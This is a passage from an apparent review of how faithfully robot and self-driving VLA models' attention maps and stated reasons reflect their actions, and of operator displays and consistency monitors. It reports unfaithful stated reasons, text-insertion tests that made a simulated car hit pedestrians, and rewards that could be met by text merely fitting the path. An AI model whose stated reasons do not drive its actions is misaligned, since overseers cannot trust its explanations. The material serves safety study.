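A month earlier, in *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported results more favorable to attention maps. They kept the scene fixed and changed only which object the instruction requested. They tested π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, along with two world-action models, which also learn to predict future images.

In simulation, the robot went towards the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts, depending on the model, and towards the requested one in at most 13%. The same problem occurred on physical robots, although the real scenes were also simple tabletop ones. In these real-world attempts, π0.5 went for the original object 81% of the time and the requested one 11% of the time. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94% and 4%.

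Both VLAs' internal activity reflected the change of wording. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the requested object from that activity, and it succeeded almost perfectly for both models. When they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5 still completed the original task in 65% of attempts on the grocery tasks, down from 98%. Where the tasks differed in their goals, its success fell to 12%.

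Jiang and colleagues then looked at name attention in an example with π0.5, where they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked it up. Here a map could have exposed the fault, because an operator who knew that the request was for BBQ sauce would have seen the attention on the wrong bottle, possibly before the arm had moved far.

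This is a single example, and the researchers do not claim that the attention caused the mistake. It also involves BBQ sauce, which Zhang and colleagues found was the only item in their five swap tasks that name attention did not single out, and the only one for which strengthening the grounding pathway gained nothing. Name attention did pick out the right item for alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice. An operator supervising this model would therefore get a useful map for some groceries and a falsely reassuring map for others, and could not tell which was which.

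The two experiments are consistent if the attention map is treated as a one-sided test. A map that highlights the wrong object is a decent reason to stop the arm, but one that highlights the right object is a poor reason to let it continue, because a second influence may be steering the arm somewhere else. When a robot usually works, its map will highlight the right object nearly all the time, so supervisors would mostly see the uninformative result.

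The papers do conflict on one point. When only the request changed, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 mostly stuck with the original object, while Zhang and colleagues found that it went to the newly requested object's training place in 157 of 200 episodes. Part of the gap may come from the layout. These tasks have only two training places between them, so a robot heading for the new object's old spot will often find the original object there, and an observer would record that it had ignored the request. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the two spots differed. Layout can't be the whole explanation, because many of Jiang and colleagues' attempts should then have ended at a third object, but 99.5% of their simulated attempts with π0.5 went to either the original object or the requested one. Differences in the trained versions of the model may account for the rest. For an operator,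 it is a little worrying that two careful groups disagree about which wrong object the same policy tends to choose.

### Attempts at better maps

If attention weights are unreliable, one remedy is to build the map from interventions. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats its own attention maps as a diagnostic aid, not as evidence of cause. The researchers gave a robot policy a small cropped picture of the cup it was supposed to pick up. When they replaced that picture with one of a different cup, the policy chose the wrong cup between 35% and 91% of the time, up from at most 1%. This establishes that the picture drives the choice, which a heat map could not have done.

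Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, used interventions to make a map and then to improve the policy. They suppress a region of the image and measure how much worse the policy becomes at predicting the action that a human demonstrator took:

*r*(*S*) = *L*(*p*₋ₛ) − *L*(*p*)

where *L* is the prediction error. This differs from the earlier formula in that it needs the correct action. A developer has that in the training data, but nobody has it for a robot at work.

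The developer would also struggle to compute such maps fast enough to show them live. Zhu and colleagues divide each camera image into a 16 by 16 grid and blur blocks of four patches, which makes 64 blocks if they do not overlap. π0.5 takes about 0.16 seconds per run on the graphics card that Zhang and colleagues used, so 65 runs in sequence, one for each block and one for the unaltered image, would take over ten seconds for one camera. A driver or warehouse operator can't use a map that is ten seconds old, though more hardware would shorten the delay. ActGaze avoids the delay by training a small add-on network, the gaze head, to predict the intervention results from the unaltered image.

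To check the gaze head, the researchers had people mark the regions relevant to each step of four delicate tasks, such as pushing a hose into an opening 0.4 millimetres wider than the hose. On average, 40.3% of the gaze head's map fell inside the marked regions, compared with 16.3% for π0.5's ordinary action attention. When the researchers then trained the policy to align its attention with the gaze head, its success rate on a real robot rose from 77% to 91.5%, over 200 attempts for each version.

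These are good results for robot performance, but weaker evidence that the map would help an operator catch faults. The marked regions are where people think the policy should look, so a high score means that the map agrees with human judgement. When a policy is faulty, a faithful map should disagree with human judgement by showing that the policy depends on the wrong thing. A gaze head that learned mostly from successful demonstrations might keep pointing at the hose opening while the policy was going wrong for some other reason.

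Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that blurring can produce images unlike those the policy saw in training, as Atrey and colleagues had warned, and that the map inherits any bias in the policy. A region's score also depends on what else is visible. If two cameras both show the worker, blurring him in one view at a time may not change the action, and he will then look irrelevant in both. Masking part of the image also would not have revealed the direct pathway in π0.5, which carries the instruction. Finding that pathway requires intervening on the instruction or the network.

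Developers sometimes save time by estimating the effect of an intervention from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, instead of running the intervention. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared such estimates with the effects of real interventions inside two VLAs, using changes to the instruction. The estimates tracked the real effects closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. The test concerned language and internal layers, so the result may not carry over to heat maps of the image. Still, it suggests that a fast method validated on one model may not work on another.

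#### Unfamiliar regions and named concepts

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, use competency maps instead of attention maps. Competency maps mark the regions of an image that make a perception model less likely to be right, often because its training data contained nothing like them. One of their methods uses a network that has learned to redraw familiar images. Where the redrawn image differs a lot from the camera image, the region is probably unfamiliar.

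A competency map is easier for the operator to use than an attention map. Heat marks areas the robot may not understand, and the operator can respond by slowing the robot or taking a closer look. The map would help with a worker in an unusual costume, or a fallen load that the detector has never encountered. It would probably help little with the swapped groceries, since every item was familiar and only the arrangement was new. Like boxes, it describes the perception model, so it would not reveal faults in the planner or policy.

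BaTCAVe, a method from Sagar and colleagues (2024), explains a robot's decisions using concepts a person can name instead of image regions. A developer supplies example images of a concept, such as a wet floor, and the method finds the corresponding pattern of activity inside the model. It then estimates how strongly that pattern influences the robot's decision and gives the estimate an uncertainty score. The "close to cyclist" reading in the test-track case had no such score, so the driver had no indication of how far to rely on it.

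Like the checkers of Cao and colleagues, concepts cover only what someone thought to include. Nobody would have listed "the place where the soup stood during training" as a concept before Zhang and colleagues found that it mattered. Sagar and colleagues present BaTCAVe as a tool for diagnosing robots after the fact, which seems the right use for it, because an engineer has time to try many concepts while an operator is limited to the few on the screen.

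### From benchmarks to operators

Most of this evidence comes from LIBERO, in which one simulated arm handles a small set of objects on a table. The real-robot tests also used arms at close range. It is unknown whether a VLA that steers a delivery robot would show the same split between attention and movement, though the direct pathway does not seem specific to tabletop tasks. The researchers also chose the faults, mostly moved objects and changed requests. The tests included nothing comparable to the dangerous faults in the warehouse example, such as a wrong prediction of where the worker will step or a brake failure.

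The statistics also make the maps look slightly better than they are. A figure such as 6.4 times the image average summarises many scenes, whereas an operator sees one map at a time, and it changes as the arm moves. A test closer to the operator's problem would measure how well the map from the first second of each episode predicts where the gripper will close. A map that predicted this no better than chance would be useless as a warning, even if it showed the attention weights with perfect accuracy.

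None of the experiments measured how people perform with attention maps, and tests on the models alone can't settle that. An operator could misread a faithful map or not look at it in time. An unfaithful map could conceivably help, if a patch of colour drew the operator's eye to a worker he had overlooked.

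## Tests of robot models: do stated reasons match the movement?

A stated reason is much easier to read than an attention map, where the operator has to work out what a patch of colour means. If a driving model writes "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and the car slows down, most people would conclude that it slowed because of the pedestrian. In 2026, several groups tested that conclusion on driving VLAs by editing the text or the camera images and measuring how the planned path changed.

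### How a driving model produces a reason and a path

Most of these tests use NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which take in video from several cameras and the car's recent motion. The model's language network writes one sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." A second network then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, using both the camera images and the numbers that the language network computed while writing the sentence.

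Other models connect reasoning to movement differently. AutoVLA writes longer reasoning, then continues the same sequence with codes for short movements. ORION answers questions about what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what to do, then compresses the result into a list of numbers that a planner uses to generate the path.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how NVIDIA labelled its training data. Each sentence goes with an explicit driving decision and mentions only the factors that motivated it. This excludes vague scene descriptions and future causes that the model could not have seen. The labels control what the model learns to write, but not how the path network uses that text.

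Let *x* stand for everything the model takes in, *r* for the text and *a* for the path. The model first draws a text and then a path:

P(*r*, *a* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) × P(*a* | *r*, *x*)

The last term contains *x* as well as *r*, so the path network can compute the path from the images alone. Training could produce a network in which P(*a* | *r*, *x*) = P(*a* | *x*) for every possible text. The model would still write a reason before each path, but the reason would have no effect on the path.

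A model's text and path would usually match even if neither influenced the other, because both respond to the same images. Suppose that, with a pedestrian ahead, a model writes "slow down" 95% of the time and independently brakes 95% of the time. Text and path then match in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or about 90%. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say the core risk of text that describes a scene is that it can look like reasoning when a separate planner produced the action.

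Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a stricter standard. A faithful model would produce a scene description, then a justification, then a decision and then a path, with each step depending only on the one before it. The images would influence the path only through the text, so overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would have to produce a right turn. They prove that a faithful model's text would always be consistent with its path, but point out that a model whose text and path are consistent may not be faithful.

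That standard is probably too strict for a model that writes one sentence. "Nudge left" doesn't specify how far to move, so the path network has to get the distance from the images. A more realistic test would measure how much of the path depends on the text.

### Consistent text that does not steer the car

A consistency test checks whether the text describes the path. A dependence test edits the text and checks whether the path changes to match. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on ORION and two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the two tests ranked the models in opposite orders.

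ORION was the most consistent. Its text and path matched on whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, the match rate fell to 47% close to crossing pedestrians and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking the lane. Some of the mismatch was due to bad timing, because Alpamayo 1.5 braked early and its text still said to brake when the car was already moving very slowly.

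For the dependence test, the researchers took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated throughout the text shortened it by 0.85 metres. Only one of the texts that the researchers wrote themselves made ORION brake more than usual, and it was an instruction to accelerate. The path was therefore responding to something in the text other than its meaning.

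Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. On the same road, a text about a stopped car shortened its two-second path by 0.39 metres, and a text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These differences accumulated as the vehicle drove. After 5.9 seconds of driving on inserted text about a car that wasn't there, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

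Nguyen and colleagues also tried the reverse, inserting "road is clear, accelerate" when there was a real obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time without the insertion, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. When the text influences the path, the explanation is more faithful, but a mistake in the text can also cause a crash. The effects may be smaller on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real video, so CARLA's images are unfamiliar to it and probably made it rely more on the text.

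### Editing the text in recorded scenes

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a broader dependence test on recorded real driving, using 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another. They let each model write its text, edited that text, fed it back and recorded the new path. Three edits changed the decision in the text by having a language model rewrite it ("nudge left" became "nudge right"), negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. Two other edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler.

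Any rewording can shift a path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused. The table gives the remainder as a share of the shift from blanking the cameras:

effect = [*D*(edited) − *D*(paraphrase)] / *D*(cameras blank)

where *D* is the average distance between the new path and the original one.

| Model | Edits that change the decision | Deletion or filler | Stated left or right matches the path |
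|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | −1% to 4% | 7% to 8% | too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 1% to 10% | 17% to 26% | 253 of 276 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 2% to 15% | 1% to 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14% to 19% | 0% to 3% | 71 of 155 |

For ORION and AutoVLA, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Giving ORION text that reversed its decision changed its path no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo 1.5 again responded most to meaning.

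Removing Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path no more than rewording the text did, although a false text moved it a good deal. A likely explanation is that the text normally repeats what the path network can already get from the images, so removing it makes little difference, while a text that contradicts the images changes the path.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between reasoning and action weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strongly causal in Alpamayo 1.5. Their measurements conflict less than these descriptions suggest. Changing one sentence had a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is not trivial given how drastic blanking them is. The simulated road was also empty, so the images contained little that could contradict the text. The text seems to be one cause of this model's path, and the images a much bigger one.

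A third result, from *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), is harder to reconcile. The researchers replaced the text of Alpamayo 1.5 with reasons that prescribed mutually inconsistent behaviour. This did not change the model's path, whichever of its inputs they masked. The path of another model, OpenREAD, also did not change as long as that model had the camera images. For OpenREAD, strong visual evidence may have outweighed the text, as the stopped car did in the simulator. That can't explain why the text had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path under any mask. But the researchers ran this probe on a single scene and offer it only as proof that such cases exist, so it is weaker evidence than results from hundreds of scenes with a paraphrase control.

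The main part of CausalDriveBench tests 13 models on 7,285 questions about what causes the car's behaviour in a scene. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with accuracy in predicting paths (*r* = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues take this as a sign that language and driving are decoupled. The result shows that a model that explains scenes well may drive badly, which matters to anyone choosing a model by its explanations. However, text may still influence driving within an individual model, because a correlation between models can be zero even if every model follows its own text.

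### Left, right and a missing truck

For the consistency test in the table's last column, Manalu and colleagues took every unedited case in which the text described a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's text was right 92% of the time and Alpamayo 1.5's 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. So AutoVLA's text mostly described the path correctly, though its meaning had little effect on the path, while Alpamayo 1.5's text had more influence but described the direction badly. The simulator results showed the same reversal, with ORION in AutoVLA's place.

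The 46% may be too harsh. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) give an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 generates text describing a planned nudge to the left on a road that bends right. The path ends 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which seems to contradict the text. But relative to the centre of the lane, the car does move left, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. If Manalu and colleagues measured the end of the path from the car's initial heading, as their description suggests, they would have missed many small nudges on bends.

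This problem would affect AutoVLA less. Its "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7 metres apart, so many of them were probably turns at junctions. The medians for Alpamayo 1.5 differed by one centimetre. A fair comparison would need the position of the lane in each scene.

Manalu and colleagues also used an image-editing model to erase the object that a driving model's text gave as its reason, then ran the driving model again on the edited video. They checked each edit by hand and threw out those that left traces, such as a glow from the missing car's tail lights. In the remaining 104 to 164 cases per model, the new text never described the erased object as present. This is good evidence that the texts respond to the scene.

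The path did not always change when the stated reason did. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck gone, its stated plan was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

### Rewarding consistency

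Developers could respond by training models to make their text match their path. After initial training, many driving models already go through reinforcement learning that rewards paths close to a human driver's. Foutter and colleagues compared the Alpamayo model before and after this stage on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether each text fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is poor evidence that a model's stated reasons have improved.

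They then built a critic, called Pinocchio, that checks five links: whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, whether the path matches the decision, and whether the path matches the justification. They trained a driving model with the results of these checks as part of the reward, and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

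| Training | Consistent on all five links | Average path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for the path only | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Path, plus a language model's comparison with expert reasons | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Path, plus Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The reward worked, but it increased path error by about 4%, and nearly four in ten outputs still failed at least one link. The improvement may be partly an artefact of the judge, because Google's Gemini both supplied the labels for training the critic and scored the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

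A more basic worry is that a model can earn this reward in two ways. It can learn to make its path follow the text, or to write text that fits the path it would have taken anyway. Both raise consistency, but only the first makes the stated reason a cause of the path. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

There is some evidence that such rewards do increase dependence. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo-R1. They credit the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 had received to align text and action. But they also report that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language network and more training data, although Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in the last stage of training. The cause therefore remains uncertain.

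Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasons to help most in unusual scenes. They used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. One model trained without the new reward wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The Pinocchio-trained model braked, as it had written it would.

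Across all 66 scenes, it responded correctly in both text and path 7.6% of the time, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement. The path was correct in 31.8% of scenes, or about 21, whether or not the text was. In about 16 of those, the text did not correctly explain the response, so an operator reading the reasons would have missed that the car was dealing with the hazard.

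### Reasons taken from a planner's own record

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, try to fix this problem in the training data. People or language models usually write the reasons in that data afterwards, by looking at what a driver did and guessing why. By contrast, a conventional rule-based planner lists the safety rules in force, generates candidate paths, rejects some, scores the rest and picks one, so a record of those steps shows what determined the path.

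The researchers ran three such planners in simulation and saved this record each time. They converted each record into text covering the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. This gave 77,558 examples from 520 driving scenarios. They used 70% of the scenarios to train a model that produces the text first and then the path, and kept the rest for validation and testing. For each type of scene, they used the planner that drove it best.

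With three cameras, the average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 for a model trained without reasons to 0.26 for one trained with detailed reasons. The share of paths that missed the target by more than a set threshold fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. Training with short reasons produced most of the improvement.

Gao and colleagues describe the resulting reasons as tied to the action "by construction". That is true of the planner, but not necessarily of the network that learned from it, which still computes P(*a* | *r*, *x*) and can base the action on *x* alone. The lower error doesn't settle this, because text can help a model without being faithful. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found in *Lost in Fog* that Alpamayo-R1 also planned better paths when it could write its reasons first (an average error of 2.0 metres instead of 2.3), although the table above shows that its path responds only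 modestly to what the text means. Gao and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the path. To show that the link survived training, they would have to edit the trained model's text, for instance by changing the active constraint from a red light to a slow car ahead, and check that the path changed accordingly.

An easier option for a company whose vehicle actually runs a rule-based planner is to show the operator the planner's record. Faithfulness is in doubt only when a network learns to imitate that record.

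### An alarm when text and path disagree

Even if a text has no influence on the path, a disagreement between them may be a sign of trouble. Yu and colleagues built a monitor based on this idea. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. People first checked the texts and judged 50 unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something that wasn't there, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. The texts were reliable in 40 of 52 cases about following another car, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding.

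Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path. The mismatched paths were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than the matched ones (2 of 74).

The monitor gives a language model the text, the path and the car's position relative to its lane, and asks for a consistency score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The results depend heavily on which model does the judging:

| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74 matched pairs) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Median time per check |
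|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 0.10 s |

With the best judge, the monitor catches 81% of mismatches and raises a false alarm on 5% of matched pairs. It is less precise as a warning of danger and flags 18 of the 91 safe paths, because many mismatches are harmless. It still does better than two simple safety monitors that don't use the text, which flag at most 4 of the 9 unsafe paths. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the best judge flags 7.

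The operator could receive the score with the judge's short explanation of the conflict. In one published example, a smaller judge explained that the text calls for keeping distance from the car ahead while the path speeds up from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second. This was a false alarm, though it would worry anyone supervising the car. The judge had no information about the car ahead, so it could not determine whether the gap was closing. An alarm of this kind also does not show whether the text or the path is wrong. Jev, the only language-based judge fast enough to keep pace with a car that plans ten times a second, gives no explanation.

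If DeepSeek checked one plan every 3.75 seconds and its false alarm rate stayed the same, an operator would get about 90 false alarms an hour from a car whose text always matched its path. The rate on ordinary roads could be quite different, since Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety. In a test with the smaller judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

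These figures also apply only after the unreliable texts have been removed, which people did by hand. Eight of the 50 pairs with unreliable texts had unsafe paths. A car that misreads the scene may well describe its unsafe path accurately.

A monitor could watch for that by checking whether the text is stable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the video in 1,996 scenes and compared Alpamayo-R1's output before and after. The path shifted 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when the text stayed the same. The published distances, 21.8 and 4.1 metres, appear to combine the shifts at all 64 points of the path. If so, the typical shift at each point was about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. Used as an alarm, a change in the text caught 65% of the large shifts and gave false alarms in 10% of the other cases.

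Such an alarm needs a clean copy of the video, which a car in fog doesn't have. Comparing the text from one moment to the next might work instead, but nobody has tested that on these data. An operator can't rely on how confident the text sounds either, because phrases like "since the lane ahead is clear" sounded just as confident when the images were badly corrupted.

### What a consistent reason is worth

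Suppose a warehouse robot writes "slowing for the worker" whenever it approaches one, but slows down only because it has reached the end of an aisle. Its policy learned to do this because workers nearly always stood at the ends of aisles in the training data. If 990 of the next 1,000 workers it approaches are standing there too, the text will match the movement 99% of the time.

In those 990 meetings, the text is useful because the operator can correctly predict from it that the robot is about to slow down, even though the stated reason is false. But the operator will also learn from it that the robot slows for people, and will expect it to slow for the ten workers who are standing in the middle of an aisle. The robot will drive at all ten. The operator can't predict this from the 99%, which comes almost entirely from scenes in which the true cause and the stated one occur together. The missing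 truck is a real example of the same kind of error, since anyone who believed the original text would have expected the path to change once the truck was gone.

A plan display would give the operator the useful part of the text, the forecast, and would also show where and how sharply the robot will slow. Text can still help when it describes moves beyond the displayed path, such as a turn at the next junction. Otherwise, it mainly adds a reason for the movement, which only dependence tests and edited scenes can support, not consistency tests.

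Current models also seem weak at the kind of reasoning an operator would need for a changed scene. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about objects that don't affect the car now but soon could, such as a pedestrian standing beside a crosswalk. The models averaged 48.5% on these questions, compared with about 46% for guessing on the benchmark as a whole. Language models graded the reasoning behind the answers and gave the lowest marks, 0.54 out of 2, for recognising the conditions under which something would matter.

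How an operator should respond to a worrying text depends on which model wrote it. If Alpamayo 1.5 writes "the road is clear" with a pedestrian in view, the simulator crashes suggest that the operator should brake at once, because that text can override what the cameras show. The same text from ORION would be a much weaker reason to brake, because ORION's path did not follow the meaning of its text. In the pedestrian scenes, 60% to 72% of its outputs mentioned things that weren't there, so an operator who braked at every false statement would constantly stop the car for errors that had no effect on its driving.

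## Simulator and photo experiments with drivers supervising automated cars

A driver at Level 2 can see the road as well as the screen, and has a few seconds to act when the car is about to do something wrong. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of which display helps drivers catch such mistakes in time. They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and gave each one of four versions of the windscreen: no display, boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, or both boxes and path. Twelve drivers used each version, six by day and six at night.

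### Four displays and six silent failures

Each driver faced six silent failures on a loop of city streets. In three of them the hazard was in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Depending on the display, the only sign of trouble on the windscreen was a missing box, a path that ran through the hazard, or both. Every driver had practised on one such failure beforehand.

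After each failure, drivers rated their own situation awareness and their trust in the car. The average awareness rating was 5.2, and the highest was 7. Drivers with only boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display and 0.45 points higher than drivers with both boxes and path. Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Compared with no display, they were 16 points higher with the path and 21 points higher with both. Boxes alone made no significant difference to trust.

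The trust result is a little odd, because drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed. Seeing a path that ran into a hazard apparently made them trust the car more than seeing no path. They may have valued the display for showing them the problem, but the ratings can't separate trust in the display from trust in the driving.

The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. They did so in 186 (85%) of the 218 events that the paper tabulates, although six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 events. On average, only 1.1 seconds were left. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time, and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. Lighting and visibility had clear effects on timing. Drivers took over 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view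 than when something hid it.

The experiment had so few drivers that finding no effect on takeovers is weak evidence against the displays. Wang and colleagues calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but more than an 85% chance of detecting a large one.

They also contradict themselves about night driving. Their results section and tables give awareness as 0.25 points lower at night, but their discussion and conclusion say it was higher and call this a "night-time vigilance effect". The tables are probably right, since takeovers at night were also later and more likely to fail.

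### An effect that runs through awareness

Although no display had a significant direct effect, Wang and colleagues report that all three improved takeovers indirectly, by raising awareness. The method behind this claim, mediation analysis, splits the effect of a display into two parts:

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c′*

Here *a* is how much the display raises awareness, and *b* is how much the tendency to take over rises with each point of awareness. Their product is the indirect effect. The direct effect, *c′*, is the display's effect by any other route, such as making drivers complacent. The table gives the published estimates for takeover success, and its last column is the sum of the indirect and direct effects.

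| Display, compared with none | Through awareness (*a* × *b*) | Direct (*c′*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Path | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Boxes and path | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The units are roughly standard deviations in the underlying tendency to take over. If 85% of drivers took over successfully without a display, an increase of 0.44 would bring that to about 93%. All three indirect effects are statistically significant, but none of the direct effects are. Wang and colleagues don't test the sums for significance, and their main tables don't give the share of successful takeovers for each display.

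In the row for the path, the direct effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.0 and 0.3, so the path may not have directly harmed drivers. Taken at face value, the estimates mean that it helped drivers by making them more aware and hurt them equally in some other way, perhaps through the extra trust.

The indirect effects are weaker evidence than their statistical significance implies. The researchers randomly assigned displays but not awareness, so it is reasonable to credit the boxes with raising awareness ratings, but less safe to credit awareness with the takeovers. Drivers rated their awareness after the event, when they knew whether they had caught the failure, and someone who has just caught one will naturally feel more aware than someone who has just missed one. In that case the takeover would explain the rating, rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing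 the outcome can influence such ratings. Endsley's finding that self-rated awareness barely correlates with objective measures is another reason for doubt.

The choice of faults also favoured the boxes, because all six failures were missed hazards, which a missing box can reveal. With a planning fault, drivers shown boxes might have felt just as aware but learned nothing about what was wrong.

The boxes were also more reliable than a real detector's. The experimenters recorded the drives in advance and left out a box only to stage a failure, so a missing box always meant a failure. Real detectors briefly lose objects and find them again. Suppose a box vanishes harmlessly for one pedestrian in 100, and the car fails to detect one in 10,000. Then only about one missing box in 100 would indicate a real failure, and a driver would soon learn to ignore missing boxes.

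### Reading a path in a photograph

In an online experiment, 394 licensed drivers in Australia looked at photographs of traffic with a car's intended path drawn on the road. The path was green if the car meant to keep its speed or accelerate, yellow if it meant to cruise and red if it meant to brake. The path was safe in some photographs and led to a crash in others. Some photographs also had blue boxes around the road users that the car had recognised. The drivers were asked under each photograph whether human intervention was required.

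Participants answered correctly 87% of the time. Adding boxes made no significant difference to accuracy, speed, trust or how useful people found the display. The average answer took 4.8 seconds when the path was unsafe and 6.0 seconds when it was safe, including the time to move the cursor and click. People made more mistakes when the path was unsafe, the case that matters more.

This shows that people can learn to read a path after a few minutes of instruction. It is much weaker evidence that they would use one to catch a fault:

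- Nobody saw boxes alone, and nobody saw a photograph without a path. The experiment therefore can't show that a path works better than boxes or better than nothing.
- The images were still and stayed on the screen until the participant answered. On the road, the car would have kept moving during those 4.8 seconds.
- The question told participants that there was something to decide. A driver supervising a real car has to notice that by himself, which is most of the difficulty in a silent failure.

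The published total of 3,151 answers is also too high for 394 people who each judged six photographs, which would give 2,364. Eight photographs each would give 3,152, so the total may include the two practice photographs, where participants had to keep trying until they got the answer right.

Even if we accept the 87% figure, it may be too low for supervision. In the earlier example, a robot meets people a thousand times and is at fault in ten of those meetings. An operator who was right 87% of the time, whether or not the robot was at fault, would catch about nine of the ten faults and make about 129 needless stops. Participants did better with safe paths than with unsafe ones, so there would probably be somewhat fewer needless stops in practice, but they would still far outnumber the useful ones.

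The boxes had no real chance to help in this experiment because the same road users had boxes around them whether the path was safe or not. A photograph with a box around a pedestrian and a green path through him depicts a planning fault, in which the car has detected him but has still planned a path that would hit him.

### A continuous path against occasional notices

The best evidence that a path display changes what drivers do comes from a 2019 experiment in Toyota's driving simulator. Forty-eight people from the company monitored a car that drove itself along an urban expressway. They kept their hands off the wheel and had instructions to take over if necessary. After about 20 minutes, the car failed to detect an object in its lane and headed straight for it.

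Half the participants had a display that constantly marked where the car would be in its lane one, two and three seconds later. The other half's display drew an arrow only when the planned path changed. Both displays also showed a yellow triangle about eight seconds before the car would reach an object it had detected ahead.

| | Continuous path | Notices of path changes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the object | 19 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
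| Time to collision when hands went on the wheel | 4.02 s | 2.20 s |
| Time to collision when the driver steered | 3.11 s | 2.02 s |

The researchers had to discard the data of four people. The remaining differences are statistically significant and large enough to matter. The drive covered 25 km in about 20 minutes, an average of about 75 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 38 metres in the extra 1.8 seconds with hands on the wheel.

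A likely reason for the difference is that, when the car had no change to announce, the display with occasional notices looked the same whether the lane was clear or the car had missed something. The display with a continuous path showed the path running into the object. Drivers had also seen the car steer around an object earlier in the test, so they knew what the path should have looked like.

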